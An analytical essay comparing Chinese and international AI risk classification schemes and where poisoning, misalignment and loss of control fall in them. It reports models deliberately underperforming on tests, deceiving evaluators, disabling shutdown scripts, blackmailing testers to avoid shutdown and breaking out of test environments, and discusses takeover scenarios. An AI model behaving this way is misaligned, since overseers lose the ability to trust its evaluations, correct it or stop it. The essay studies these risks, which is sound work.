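An impact above 7 counts as "severe" and a likelihood above 7 as "frequent". Together they make the risk high.

The arithmetic is right, but the evidence behind the example is weaker than it looks. Jia and colleagues mistakenly apply the original study's percentages, including the 22 per cent for severe harm or death, to all 500 answers. In that study, *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines*, Andrikyan, Sametinger and Kosfeld (2024) asked seven experts to judge only 20 of the answers. According to the BMJ Group, whose journal published the research, these 20 had seemed inaccurate, incomplete or possibly dangerous. Since 22 per cent of 20 is 4.4, the percentages are presumably shares of the experts' individual ratings.

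The full set of answers was much better. Andrikyan and colleagues found an average accuracy of 88.7 per cent. The BMJ Group reports that 126 of 484 answers contained something that didn't match the reference information, and 16 were entirely inconsistent with it. This is still a poor record for medical advice, but it doesn't mean a patient had a one in five chance of a potentially fatal answer.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 838* also gives the percentages without mentioning the subset. Jia and colleagues used that database for their cases but cite the original paper for this example, so it isn't clear where their mistake came from.

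Correcting the mistake wouldn't change the grade. A severe risk counts as high if its likelihood is above 3. With exploitability at 8 and discoverability at 6, the chatbot's likelihood can't fall below 4.8, even if its dangerous errors are so hard to reproduce that reproducibility gets the lowest possible score of 1. Only a lower impact score could reduce the grade. If the score for number of users stayed at 9, a damage score of 6 would keep the risk high and a score of 5 would make it medium.

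This may be a sensible policy for advice that can kill people, but it leaves the likelihood score with little effect on the result in the example. The discoverability score is also odd for an endogenous risk. The formula gives a flaw a higher likelihood if it is easy to find, which makes sense when attackers are looking for it. But an error that is hard to notice gets a lower likelihood, even though it puts a patient in more danger. The trigger test separates attacks from mistakes, but the same scoring method may not suit both.

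The three grades also leave out catastrophic risks, which Jia and colleagues reserve for separate assessment by experts.

### What the validation supports

To test the scheme, Jia and colleagues asked three more experts to apply it to seven AI applications already in use. The researchers report that it covered "over 85 per cent" of risks and classified "over 87 per cent" correctly. Their table of results contains no such percentages, which suggests that the figures did not come from a count.

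| Measure | Rating in the table | Agreement among experts | Claim in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of risks | 4.2 out of 5 | 0.85 | Over 85% |
| Accuracy of classification | 4.3 out of 5 | 0.87 | Over 87% |

The percentages in the text match the agreement coefficients rather than the ratings, which would be 84 and 86 per cent. Somebody most likely mistook agreement for performance. The researchers could have measured coverage and accuracy separately and left the results out of the table, but then the matching digits would be an unlikely coincidence.

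An agreement of 0.87 means that the experts gave similar ratings. It does not mean that the scheme classifies 87 per cent of risks correctly or covers 87 per cent of them. To measure accuracy, the researchers would have needed a set of cases with known correct classes, and to measure coverage, a list of risks compiled independently of the scheme, but they describe neither.

A few specialists, then, seem to have found the scheme fairly complete, clear and usable, and to have mostly agreed with one another. The experts also used the same combination of language models and human review that had produced the scheme. A harder test would be to ask people who had never seen the scheme to classify mixed cases, such as the memorised medical record, and see whether they chose the same class for each.

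### Poisoned data and altered pictures

TC260, like Gu and colleagues, classifies risks by where the weakness lies, not by who triggered the problem. The official list would therefore differ from one based on a trigger test, even if that test were perfectly consistent. The first version of TC260's Framework listed poisoned training data and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model go wrong) as inherent risks, while Jia and colleagues put both in the application class. Version 3.0 still treats poisoning as endogenous, along with attacks that insert hidden instructions, which Jia and colleagues call prompt manipulation.

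The difference is easier to see in a grid that sorts risks by whether the cause is inside or outside the system and whether the harm is inside or outside it. Harm inside the system means damage to the model or its output that hasn't yet affected anyone.

| | Harm inside the system | Harm outside the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause inside** | A model invents a drug dosage, and a pharmacist catches it | A model invents a drug dosage, and a patient takes it |
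| **Cause outside** | An attacker poisons the training data, and the model learns a false pattern | A criminal uses a sound video model to defraud a company |

The trigger test sorts risks by row, with the top row endogenous and the bottom row application risk. A scheme that separates a system's problems from their effects on the world, as CAICT's 2024 report mostly does, sorts them by column, with the left column endogenous and the right column derivative. Both treat the dosage the pharmacist caught as endogenous and the fraud as not endogenous, so the disputes are about the other two boxes. Data poisoning and adversarial examples start at the bottom left, because an outside cause damages the model, and the poisoned patient is at the top right.

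An event can also start in one category and extend into the other. If someone alters a stop sign and a car's model misreads it, the harm is at first inside the system. If the car then hits a cyclist, the event also counts as a derivative problem under a scheme that sorts by harm, even though the attack and the weakness haven't changed.

"Cause" is ambiguous too. The error required both the altered sign and the model's weakness. A model that could read the altered sign would have been unaffected, and the weakness might have stayed hidden if nobody had altered the sign. An engineer will usually call the weakness the cause, because an engineer can fix it, while a police officer will look for the person who altered the sign. The grid shows that authors have chosen differently, but not which choice is correct.

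Sorting by trigger is difficult in practice when nobody knows what the outsider intended. Suppose a model has learned from a website that a harmless herb cures diabetes. The page's author may have believed the claim or may have planted it to corrupt AI models. Under the narrow trigger test, a sincere mistake creates an endogenous risk, while a planted falsehood creates an application risk. The developer sees only a false sentence in the training data and has to remove it either way. TC260 avoided this difficulty in 2024 by covering false content and deliberate poisoning in a single entry.

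TC260 doesn't always classify risks by where the weakness lies. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can inherit that model's security flaws. TC260 listed this as an application risk in 2024, even though the flaw is inside the model. The classification makes sense as a warning to companies that reuse models, but it doesn't reflect where the problem began.

The boundary of "the system" is harder to draw once a model can act. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report whose writing group was mainly Chinese, describes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in July 2025, although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. No attacker was involved, so the incident is endogenous by the trigger test. The harm was inside the system only if the database was part of it. The database held the company's records, which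 suggests it was outside, but the agent had enough access to delete it, so an engineer might reasonably have counted it as part of the system.

The bottom right of the grid has a different problem because it includes both deepfake fraud and job losses that follow when an employer buys software that works well. Version 3.0 of the Framework puts them in separate classes, in effect according to whether somebody misused the technology. None of the 28 types in Jia and colleagues' scheme covers job losses. Adding a third class therefore helps with these cases, but it does not settle the argument about poisoning.

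### Other Chinese schemes

Wu and colleagues, who come from safety science, treat data poisoning as both a problem of the AI system and an attack from outside. Their first category covers problems of the system itself, including polluted training data, hijacked interfaces and unreliable chips. Within it, they separate "endogenous risks", such as design defects, from "exogenous attacks", such as misleading inputs and contaminated supplies.

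This arrangement loses less information than a single choice between two classes. It may also better suit Wu and colleagues' purpose, which is to design university courses. Students learning to protect AI systems have to understand both defects and attacks, so teaching the two in separate departments would be wasteful. The other two categories, using AI to improve safety elsewhere and governing the new problems AI creates, would each become a discipline of its own. Wu and colleagues accept that the categories overlap.

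They don't keep entirely to their own arrangement, though. They say that traditional information security deals with outside threats and their new discipline with endogenous risks, yet they list defence against outside attacks among the things the new discipline should study.

Weng divides AI risk by whether people saw it coming, rather than by cause or harm. This "dual form" is easy to confuse with endogenous and derivative security. One form is the "black swan", a sudden crisis that nobody foresaw, such as an untraceable fatal error by a medical AI. The other is the "grey rhino", a visible danger that grows while people ignore it, such as racial bias in face recognition.

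Both examples would be endogenous under the trigger test. Weng's distinction is about how much warning people get, so it can be combined with the other schemes. An attack can be a complete surprise, or it can exploit a vulnerability that engineers have complained about for years.

Weng traces both black swans and grey rhinos to technical features of AI. People and AI systems can't fully explain their reasoning to each other, and automated decisions can happen too quickly for anyone to reverse. These features explain the black swans better than the grey rhinos. By Weng's own account, people saw the bias in face recognition early on but excused it, partly because of commercial interests, so the problem isn't only technical.

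Weng's other argument applies more directly to any division into causes and effects. Weng says most risk management follows a danger from its development to its result and then stops, although the result can start a new process. The article's examples include carbon emissions that leave later generations with more to cut, and biometric data collected today that a more powerful AI might later misuse. In the second example, a derivative problem of one system gives another system data it might misuse. The labels still apply at each step, but an analyst has to say which system and which moment they refer to.

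The World Internet Conference's report sorts risks by their main impact into five classes: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, effects on society and thought, and catastrophic or existential risks. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge jointly led the program behind the report, and CAICT staff were among the contributors.

In its report, the World Internet Conference partly answers the complaint that research on AI risk is fragmented. It argues that existing frameworks sort risks by source, consequence, setting or applicable rules, and that these approaches complement one another. It gives the Framework's three classes as one example. It also accepts that one incident often involves several of its own five classes, and classifies each incident by its main impact.

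This answer works well for understanding a single incident. A hospital can record that an attack started outside, exploited a weakness inside and delayed forty operations, without choosing between those facts. It works less well for counting incidents. If Jia and colleagues had sorted by the location of the weakness, many of their 268 application cases would have counted as endogenous. They don't publish a count for each category, so readers can't recalculate the split from the article.

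### The International AI Safety Report's three classes

Schemes outside China have this problem too. More than 100 independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies. It also divides risks into three classes, which look much like those in version 3.0 of the Framework.

| Class in the international report | What it covers | Nearest class in Framework 3.0 | Main difference |
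|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deliberate harm, such as fraud, cyberattacks and help with weapons | Application | The Framework also covers careless misuse and agents' mistakes |
| Malfunctions | Systems that fail or behave in unexpected, harmful ways | Endogenous | The Framework also covers weaknesses that attackers exploit |
| Systemic risks | Effects of widespread use on jobs and human autonomy | Derivative | The Framework also covers the environment, culture and ethics |

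Malfunction is narrower than endogenous risk in one way and broader in another. Model theft isn't a malfunction, since a stolen model may work perfectly, but TC260 listed it as an inherent risk in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes loss of control as a malfunction, while version 3.0 of the Framework classes AI escaping human control as a derivative risk.

The classifications also differ in how they treat careless users. An office worker who pastes a confidential contract into a chatbot means no harm, so the leak isn't malicious use, and it isn't obviously a malfunction, since the chatbot may be working normally. TC260 has counted such leaks as an application risk since 2024, which gives employers a clearer place to look for advice.

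Some risks are also hard to classify in the international report. It covers manipulation under malicious use, but notes that some harms, such as dependence on AI, occur without anyone intending them. It returns to AI companions under systemic risks, where it reports that a small share of users show increased loneliness and less contact with other people. Emotional dependence has been just as hard to place in the Chinese Framework.

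The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that its categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. This claim is more modest than the "clear boundaries" and "low overlap" that Jia and colleagues report for their categories, and it fits the evidence better. For example, a lonely user's attachment to a chatbot can depend at once on the model's habit of flattery, the company's wish to keep people talking, and the user's lack of anyone else to talk to.

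## Where does misalignment fall?

Misalignment belongs mainly in the endogenous class, and since September 2026 the official Framework has listed several symptoms of misalignment there. Earlier lists mostly left it out. Neither version 1.0 of the Framework nor the study of 523 cases by Jia and colleagues has an endogenous entry for a model that deceives its testers or pursues a goal nobody gave it.

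*Reward gaming* and *deception* are often signs of misalignment. Reward gaming means earning a high score in a way that the people who designed the scoring didn't intend. Deception means misleading users or testers about what the model has done or can do.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

Developers can't write "do what the doctors want" directly into a model, so they choose examples and a measurable target, and training adjusts the model until it scores well. The examples may be poor, the target may differ from what the developers want, or the model may learn to hit the target in a way they never thought of.

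In the invented hospital, suppose the developers want short queues. They give the scan reader one point for each patient it marks "not urgent" and take away five for each collapsed lung it misses. A hundred scans are doubtful, ten of them show a collapsed lung, and the model can't tell which ten. If it marks all hundred patients as urgent, it scores 0. If it marks them all as not urgent, it scores

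100 − 5 × 10 = 50

Training therefore pushes the model to ignore the doubtful cases. Caution would score better only if the penalty for each missed lung were more than ten points. The scans are genuine and nobody has attacked the model, so the problem comes entirely from the target.

This fits Jia and colleagues' account of endogenous risk, which includes unexpected spontaneous behaviour (非预期自发行为) and conflicts between a model's training goals. They also list alignment training as one of the processes that can produce unintended results. In their sample card on the "DAN" jailbreak, they note that safety and obedience to instructions are both goals of alignment and may conflict.

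One objection is that misalignment is a mismatch between a model and somebody's wishes, which are outside the model. After an earthquake, doctors in a field hospital might want to see only the definite emergencies first. The same scan reader might then suit them well, although nothing inside it has changed. A list of a model's faults can't fully describe such a mismatch, but it can describe how the model came to behave as it does, which a developer needs to know to change it.

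Misalignment can also come from outside. For example, an attacker might fine-tune a model (train it further on selected examples) to favour one company's drugs. As with poisoned data, Jia and colleagues would call this an application risk, while TC260 lists tampering with a model's weights as endogenous in version 3.0.

### What the early lists left out

Jia and colleagues divide endogenous risk into hallucination, bias, limits and transparency, and privacy. Some deception could be misclassified as hallucination. If a model tells its tester that it has deleted a file when it has kept a copy, someone who judged only the output might record the false statement as a factual hallucination. But giving the model better reference material would not stop it from lying.

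The category of limits, by contrast, covers models that attempt tasks beyond their ability without indicating it, but not models that hide an ability they have.

The method may explain these omissions. Jia and colleagues formed their types by grouping similar cases, and the cases end in December 2024, so a behaviour rarely reported by then was unlikely to form a group. They also assume that language models still operate in controlled settings and behave predictably, which is part of their reason for using only three grades of risk. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test would weaken that assumption, because developers base many of their predictions on tests. Reviewers can extend the scheme, however, by adding features to the cards when the existing ones don't fit a case.

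In version 1.0 of the Framework, TC260 listed two inherent risks that come close to misalignment: poor explainability and poor robustness. The scan reader could be misaligned without having either problem, because its developers can explain exactly why it marks doubtful cases as not urgent, and it may do so reliably in every hospital.

TC260's 2024 list of risks includes "deceptive interactions", in which people trick an AI system into leaking data, but has no entry for a system that deceives people.

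Chinese specialists were nevertheless discussing alignment in connection with version 1.0. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that a researcher at a government centre for evaluating information security drew attention to the Framework's provisions on value alignment. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan that proposed new standards on "safety alignment". The committee was therefore treating alignment as a task for developers before it listed deceptive models as a risk.

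It is harder to tell where misalignment falls in version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer identify abuse of open-source models and loss of control as growing concerns in 2025, but neither is the same as misalignment. In China Daily, Wen credits version 2.0 with establishing fundamental principles for trustworthy AI. Version 3.0 lists its own such principles in an appendix, apart from the three classes of risk. A call for value alignment in such a list gives developers a goal, but it doesn't determine which class of risk a failure belongs to.

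CAICT settled the question for deception before TC260 did, by discussing it among endogenous problems in its January 2026 report.

### Deception and reward gaming in version 3.0

TC260 followed in September 2026 with an endogenous entry called 行为偏离预期, "behaviour departing from expectations". It covers the risk that a model will break rules and get around safeguards to complete a task or reach a goal. The model may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

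A box beside the entry gives examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports. Some models recognised that they were being tested and, to get a more favourable result, deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others exploited flaws in the test environment to raise their scores, and broke into real outside systems in the process.

A model can also game a test by deliberately doing badly. Suppose a regulator tests whether a model can write malware, and will restrict it if it can. A model that fails on purpose avoids the restriction, and the regulator wrongly concludes that it is harmless. TC260 warns that behaviour like this challenges the validity of safety tests.

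Reward gaming is therefore in the endogenous class, though TC260 doesn't use the term. The class has no entry for more ordinary forms of reward gaming, such as flattery. If people give higher ratings to chatbots that agree with them, a chatbot can learn to praise a bad business plan without breaking any rule or escaping containment.

The entry also doesn't specify whose goal the model is pursuing. A model that breaks rules to finish its assigned work is pursuing the right goal by unacceptable means, while one that hides its abilities to avoid retraining may have a goal its developers don't share. The heading could cover both cases, but TC260 describes the first much more clearly.

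Two other endogenous entries deal with causes: inadequate safety alignment during training, which leaves a model unable to internalise safety rules, and false or biased training data, which affects the alignment of the model's values. TC260 doesn't explicitly connect either entry to deception, but together they support the case for looking inside the system.

TC260 puts some closely related behaviour in the application class. It lists agents that misunderstand what a user wants, stray from their planned course or have their goals hijacked. It gives design limits, changes in the environment and malicious interference as possible causes. Another entry covers an agent that has a legitimate task but forms its own intention to attack a computer system.

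The same trained tendency can therefore appear in two classes. A model that ignores limits to succeed has an endogenous problem, but if someone connects it to a network and it attacks a server, the attack is an application risk. The split has some logic, because a model with no network access can't attack a server. But TC260 blames a combination of weak restraints on the model, poor isolation and inadequate monitoring, so a company that read only the application entry could miss part of the explanation.

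### What does 对齐 mean?

The Chinese word for alignment, 对齐 (*duiqi*), ordinarily means lining things up, such as the left edges of paragraphs. In writing on AI, it can mean aligning a model with a person's intentions, a society's values or a set of rules about what the model may produce. Authors often switch between these meanings without saying so.

Rules about content are prominent in Chinese policy and engineering. Jia and colleagues group content filters, safety guardrails, bias reduction and privacy protection as "defence and alignment" measures. TC260 is concerned that training data that damages value alignment could lead to illegal output, among other results.

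Some of the technical papers that Concordia AI summarises use alignment in much the same way. Researchers in Hong Kong and Shanghai developed LibraAlign, which trains models to distinguish legitimate questions about making chemicals from dangerous ones. A team from Hong Kong, Harbin and Microsoft studied how alignment works inside a model by looking at its refusals. They found that one main direction in the model's internal activity controls most refusals, with smaller directions for related behaviour such as tone and role-play.

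Other Chinese researchers are closer to the sense of misalignment that concerns human intentions. They study how people can supervise a system more capable than themselves. If a supervisor can't tell a good answer from a persuasive bad one, training will sometimes reward the bad one.

A team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Xiaohongshu proposed that people should judge criticisms of an answer, or criticisms of those criticisms, instead of the answer itself. In their experiments, people often found this easier and made more accurate judgements, but current AI models struggled to criticise their own work in the same way. Researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy had two strong models debate each other, which helped a weaker model learn to supervise a stronger one.

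Social values are a third possibility. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values", so a developer there who works on value alignment may have both public morality and legal compliance in mind.

These aims can conflict even in a small case. A tenant who has locked herself out asks a chatbot how to open her front door. Explaining would follow her intention, but refusing may follow a rule against teaching burglary, so either answer could count as aligned.

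The meaning of "alignment" also affects which class a failure belongs to. If alignment means obeying content rules, every successful jailbreak is an alignment failure. Jia and colleagues, however, call jailbreaks application risks because a user sets them off. If alignment means following a user's intentions, a failure usually needs no attacker and is endogenous.

*Nuclear Deployed*, a March 2025 paper with authors from Tsinghua University, provides a clearer endogenous case. The researchers ran 14,400 simulations with 12 language models in situations such as war. Without any malicious prompt, many models chose harmful actions and then tried to cover them up, and models with stronger reasoning were often more dangerous. The researchers designed the situations so that being helpful, harmless and honest would conflict, so the results don't show how often models would behave this way in office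 work.

### A Fudan report with different classes

In July 2026 Yang, Chen and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report on risk and ethics in an age of superintelligence. They separate "empirical" risks, which come with today's AI and its near successors, from "ontological" ones (存在论风险), in which superintelligence changes the way people exist. They don't sort risks into endogenous and derivative.

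Their empirical list includes deception, along with hallucination, misuse and information cocoons. It therefore mixes a model's own behaviour with what people do with models, which the trigger test would keep separate. Elsewhere they sort ethical problems by how capable the AI is, and "inconsistent goals" (目标不一致) first become a central concern with general AI. They reason that when a system can divide up a task and choose its own methods, a single instruction no longer fully determines its behaviour.

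They are less worried about value alignment itself. In a table on ethics and innovation, they list it with privacy among the problems that engineers can handle effectively and that won't cause a social crisis. This is hard to reconcile with their concern about general AI whose goals differ from ours. But the same table also uses 对齐化, roughly "alignment-type", for problems that nobody can remove by writing code, so they may mean more than one thing by alignment.

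Yang, Chen and colleagues want to replace one-way alignment, in which people shape a machine, with a two-way contract (共契). An AI system would stop when it met a moral conflict it couldn't resolve. A committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public would then settle the conflict, and their decision would become a new rule for the system.

To detect such conflicts, they propose comparing the model with a reference model as it processes a text, word by word. (Strictly, models work with *tokens*, which can be parts of words.) If the model gave a word probability *p* and the reference gave it probability *q*, the "moral friction" from that word is

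friction = ln *q* − ln *p*

The system adds these figures and triggers a review when the total passes a threshold, which is 0.5 in the sample code. If the model gave a word a probability of 0.25 and the reference gave it 0.5, the friction is ln 2, or about 0.69, so a single surprising word could trigger a review.

This method measures how surprised the model is, which is a poor guide to whether it is misaligned. An unfamiliar surname could produce high friction without raising any moral issue, while a model that had confidently learned to deceive its testers might produce very little. The method could perhaps catch some situations that a model's training hadn't prepared it for, but finding a hidden goal would require a different test.

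The contract does deal with disagreement about values, which simple talk of alignment hides. The authors expect judgements about theft to be similar across cultures and judgements about abortion to fall into separate groups. They want the system to leave room for both groups instead of forcing them into one. On this view, a model could do exactly what one group wanted and still be misaligned with another.

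### When the simulation was real

An invented case shows how the schemes differ. A company tests whether a model can break into computer systems, and tells it that everything it can reach is a simulation. But a configuration error has connected the model to the internet, and it breaks into a real shop's server. The customer orders it finds there suggest that the shop is real, but it carries on with its task. It doesn't try to hide what it has done.

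In version 3.0, TC260 has classified reported events of this general kind. The other placements in the table are inferences from each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger test, narrow version | Endogenous | Nobody attacked the model or wanted it to enter real systems |
| Trigger test, broad version | Application | A mistake by people changed the model's environment |
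| Framework 1.0 | No clear place | Robustness is the nearest inherent risk, and the entry on cyberattacks concerns abuse of AI |
| Framework 2.0 | Probably as in 1.0 | The inherent class kept its three groups |
| Framework 3.0 | Endogenous and application | One entry covers the unexpected behaviour, another an agent's unprompted attack |

The narrow trigger test needs care here because the testers do ask for attacks. But they want attacks on a simulated target and aren't trying to make the model misbehave, so they lack the kind of intention to attack that Jia and colleagues require for an application risk.

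Version 3.0 doesn't fit the invented case exactly either. TC260's endogenous example concerns models that broke out to raise their test scores, while this model is only reckless in pursuing its task. The application entry fits better in one respect, since it covers agents with legitimate tasks, but this model was instructed to attack something and doesn't have to form that intention itself.

One could also argue that this is an ordinary accident and that "misaligned" is too strong a word, since the model does roughly what the testers asked and people made the configuration error. The case for misalignment rests on the model finding customer orders, a sign that it is in a real system and not a test, and continuing anyway.

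Under version 3.0, the testers' mistake might also be endogenous. TC260 classes badly configured components as endogenous, including the platforms that AI systems run on. If the faulty connection was part of such a platform, the testers' mistake and the model's reckless behavior would fall in the same class, even though an engineer could fix the connection in an afternoon and would probably have to retrain the model to make it more careful.

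## Where does loss of control fall?

TC260 now puts loss of control in all three classes of risk. Version 3.0 of its Framework lists AI escaping human control as a derivative risk, models that refuse to shut down as an endogenous risk, and agents that start cyberattacks by themselves as an application risk.

In 2024 and 2025, its main entry on loss of control described a future machine that becomes self-aware and competes with people for power. The entry was in the application class in 2024 and moved to the derivative class in 2025.

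### A takeover among the ethical risks

According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, version 1.0 of TC260's framework was the first Chinese AI safety framework with an explicit loss-of-control scenario. In that scenario, the last of the framework's 26 entries, TC260 described an AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks outside power and tries to seize control from humans.

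Listing all these steps in one entry made the ordinary ones look as remote as the strangest. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades without any awareness, and a program with a stolen credit card could rent a server. Self-awareness is different because researchers have no agreed test for it.

The application class was an odd place for this scenario. China Media Project's *responding to ai risks* (2024) describes the class as covering the technology's "possible misuse or abuse with harmful outcomes", but an AI that seizes power for its own purposes is not being misused by anyone. TC260 may have thought that a struggle between people and machines was closer to an ethical problem than to a software fault.

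In version 2.0, TC260 moved the scenario to its new derivative class, under a heading about the awakening of "self-awareness" and escape from human control. The steps in the scenario are almost the same as before, but they now follow a sudden and unexpected "leap" (跃迁) in AI's intelligence. The legal scholar Li Qiang quotes the entry in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual publication from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University.

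A leap would leave people little time to react, and they could learn little about the current model from tests run a month earlier. The new wording also narrows the scenario, because the entry doesn't describe how people could lose control gradually by handing over one decision after another.

In 2025, the loss-of-control scenario moved from a class about misuse to one containing dangers that mostly develop slowly. It was listed alongside subjects such as falling demand for labour, as Jiang reported in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025). A labour ministry can adjust its policies as employment falls over ten years, but it couldn't respond to the sudden leap in this scenario.

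### Human survival as a principle

TC260 also added a principle to the Framework in 2025, 可信应用、防范失控, which The Straits Times translates as "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The four principles in Version 1.0 covered prudence, flexible governance, coordination and international cooperation, and none mentioned human control. Under the new principle, TC260 promised to guard strictly against loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development.

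Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, considers this a "major leap" in the logic of governance. In a commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website, which Jiang summarises, Wang argued that the main aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang named national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival as the bottom line. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also read the principle as a guard against runaway risks to human survival.

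These readings are weak evidence of how much the drafters worried about loss of control compared with other dangers. Hong's explanation follows the text of the principle almost word for word, and a commentator on the regulator's own website is unlikely to call its new principle unimportant.

Wang is probably right about where to look, though, because a principle applies to the whole Framework. Anyone who read only the entry on self-awareness, which is listed with entries on jobs and water, would underestimate the importance of human control in version 2.0. Wang also argued that the new content extended AI safety beyond familiar subjects such as harmful content to social structures, scientific activity and the survival of humanity. On this view, it makes sense to put loss of control in the derivative class because that is where TC260 considers the largest effects of AI.

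### What is out of control?

The Chinese word 失控 ("loss of control") has several meanings in these documents, and some don't involve an AI that resists people. In the glossary, Li reports that Chinese writers had no established definition of the term as applied to AI, and starts from the ordinary meaning of control. One of Li's words for control is 驾驭, which originally meant driving a horse and carriage.

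Li distinguishes two dimensions of loss of control. A system can stop following rules or human wishes, like a horse that bolts. People can also lose the ability to manage a system, like a rider who has dropped the reins, even if the system is still doing what they want.

Li's proposed definition counts an AI system as out of control if either it doesn't operate according to the goals people intended or people can't effectively supervise it and intervene. The first condition is very close to misalignment. Under this definition, the hospital's scan reader that learned to call doubtful cases "not urgent" would be out of control even if a nurse could switch it off at any time. A definition limited to systems that people can no longer direct, correct or stop would cover far fewer cases.

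The two halves also suggest different classes. A system that departs from its intended goals has an internal fault, so the problem is endogenous. When people lose the ability to supervise a system, the problem lies partly with them, their organisations and the number of decisions they have handed over, so the risk is closer to derivative.

To make "control" more precise, Li suggests borrowing two tests from international law on states and armed groups. A state has "overall control" of a group if it funds, trains or equips the group and also organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular acts.

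Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent a budget and a general plan, and the agent buys 400 office chairs. The company has overall control of the agent but not effective control of the purchase, because nobody told the agent to buy the chairs. Under the effective control test, most useful agents would be out of control much of the time, since people use agents to avoid directing every step. Both tests seem more useful for deciding who should pay for the chairs than for deciding whether anyone could have stopped the order.

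Tsinghua CISS also records two narrower uses of 失控 (loss of control). A 2025 white paper on agents defines "behavioural loss of control" as an agent leaving its preset course, with unpredictable physical consequences. The possible causes are a badly matched objective, a failure to manage resources, or drift as the agent evolves. All of these lie inside the agent, so this would count as an endogenous risk under the trigger test.

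The other use of "loss of control" comes from version 2.0, in which TC260 warned of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Training data include some of the basic theory, and extremists could use a model to learn it and then design or make a weapon. This is misuse, because the model does what its user wants, and in 2024 TC260 had listed the same danger under "misuse of dual-use items and technologies".

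失控 can also mean an ordinary breakdown. In version 1.0, TC260 listed "loss of control caused by improper use or external attacks" alongside poor performance and interruptions. A delivery van whose brakes stop working after someone hacks it would be an example. In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued guidelines on agents that, according to The Straits Times, name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The other risks listed are data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, so the term probably refers to technical failures.

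Counting mentions of 失控 would therefore overstate official concern about runaway AI, because some mentions are about terrorists or faulty vans. The table separates the main uses in the Framework.

| Version | What escapes control | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | A system in transport, medicine or another field, after misuse or attack | Application |
| 1.0 | A future AI that becomes self-aware and tries to seize power | Application, under ethics |
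| 2.0 | Knowledge of how to make weapons | Application |
| 2.0 | A future AI that becomes self-aware after a sudden leap | Derivative |
| 3.0 | A model that refuses to shut down or takes resources without permission | Endogenous |
| 3.0 | An agent that starts a cyberattack, or one robot in a fleet | Application |
| 3.0 | AI that escapes human control | Derivative |

### How version 3.0 divides the old scenario

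When TC260 introduces the derivative class in version 3.0, it uses the same phrase for escaping human control, 脱离人类控制, as the heading of the 2025 entry.

Part of the 2024 takeover scenario also appears in the endogenous class. That scenario began with an AI obtaining outside resources on its own. In its 2026 entry on behaviour that departs from expectations, TC260 lists the possibility that a model may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation just to finish a task. The entry doesn't require the model to be self-aware.

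In the box of examples beside the entry, TC260 describes models that were told to shut down but changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. It warns that such behaviour could let a model avoid human intervention and challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI. An operator who orders a program to stop and finds it still running has lost control of it, at least temporarily.

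CAICT had already classed refusal to shut down as an endogenous problem in January 2026. It cited experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, despite explicit instructions to allow it. If every test has the same 7 per cent chance of refusal, the chance of seeing no refusals in ten tests is about 48 per cent (0.93¹⁰).

CAICT also cited safety tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail testers into cancelling its shutdown in up to 84 per cent of trials. Both figures come from staged situations, but they show that a model can resist shutdown without being the self-aware machine of the 2024 scenario. CAICT discussed such machines only in its closing remarks on the distant future, where it said nobody could be sure their behaviour would stay in line with humanity's core interests.

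Alongside its application entry on agents that start cyberattacks, TC260 says that advanced models in research and tests have repeatedly carried out multi-step simulated attacks on their own, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks. In the same class, it also uses 失控 (loss of control) for the failure of a single machine in a fleet.

TC260 has rewritten the principle on loss of control as well. In 2025 it was about risks that threaten human survival. In version 3.0 it begins with agents whose behaviour goes out of control, a problem that a company could face this year and that TC260 calls a prominent risk. Human survival is still mentioned in the first principle, on ensuring safety, and TC260 also calls for research on shared rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

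In the preface, TC260 raises a broader concern that doesn't depend on any one system. It says AI is already showing signs of speeding up its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. In 2025 it had only declined to rule out a future leap. TC260 now asks whether the technology's speed and direction might go beyond what people can predict and control. Every model in such a process could work properly and obey its operators while the developers, as a group, understood less and less of what they were building.

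### Cause, consequence and timing

The argument for classing loss of control as endogenous is that its cause lies inside the model. A model that refuses to shut down learned to refuse in training, nobody outside has to provoke it, and its developer is best placed to find the problem. CAICT has classed loss of control as endogenous since December 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly treats it as a malfunction.

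But control also depends on the people around a model. Ma Xingjun, a Fudan University researcher who works on safe self-improving AI, told the news site The Paper in September 2026 that when AI produces very complicated code and very long reports, people have trouble reviewing them. They can only ask the AI about its work, and they can't easily tell whether its answers are reliable.

An inspection of such a model might find no faults. A company that asked for shorter reports and had enough engineers to read them could keep the same model under firm control. Calling the lack of engineers a flaw inside the AI would be strange, unless "inside" included the whole company.

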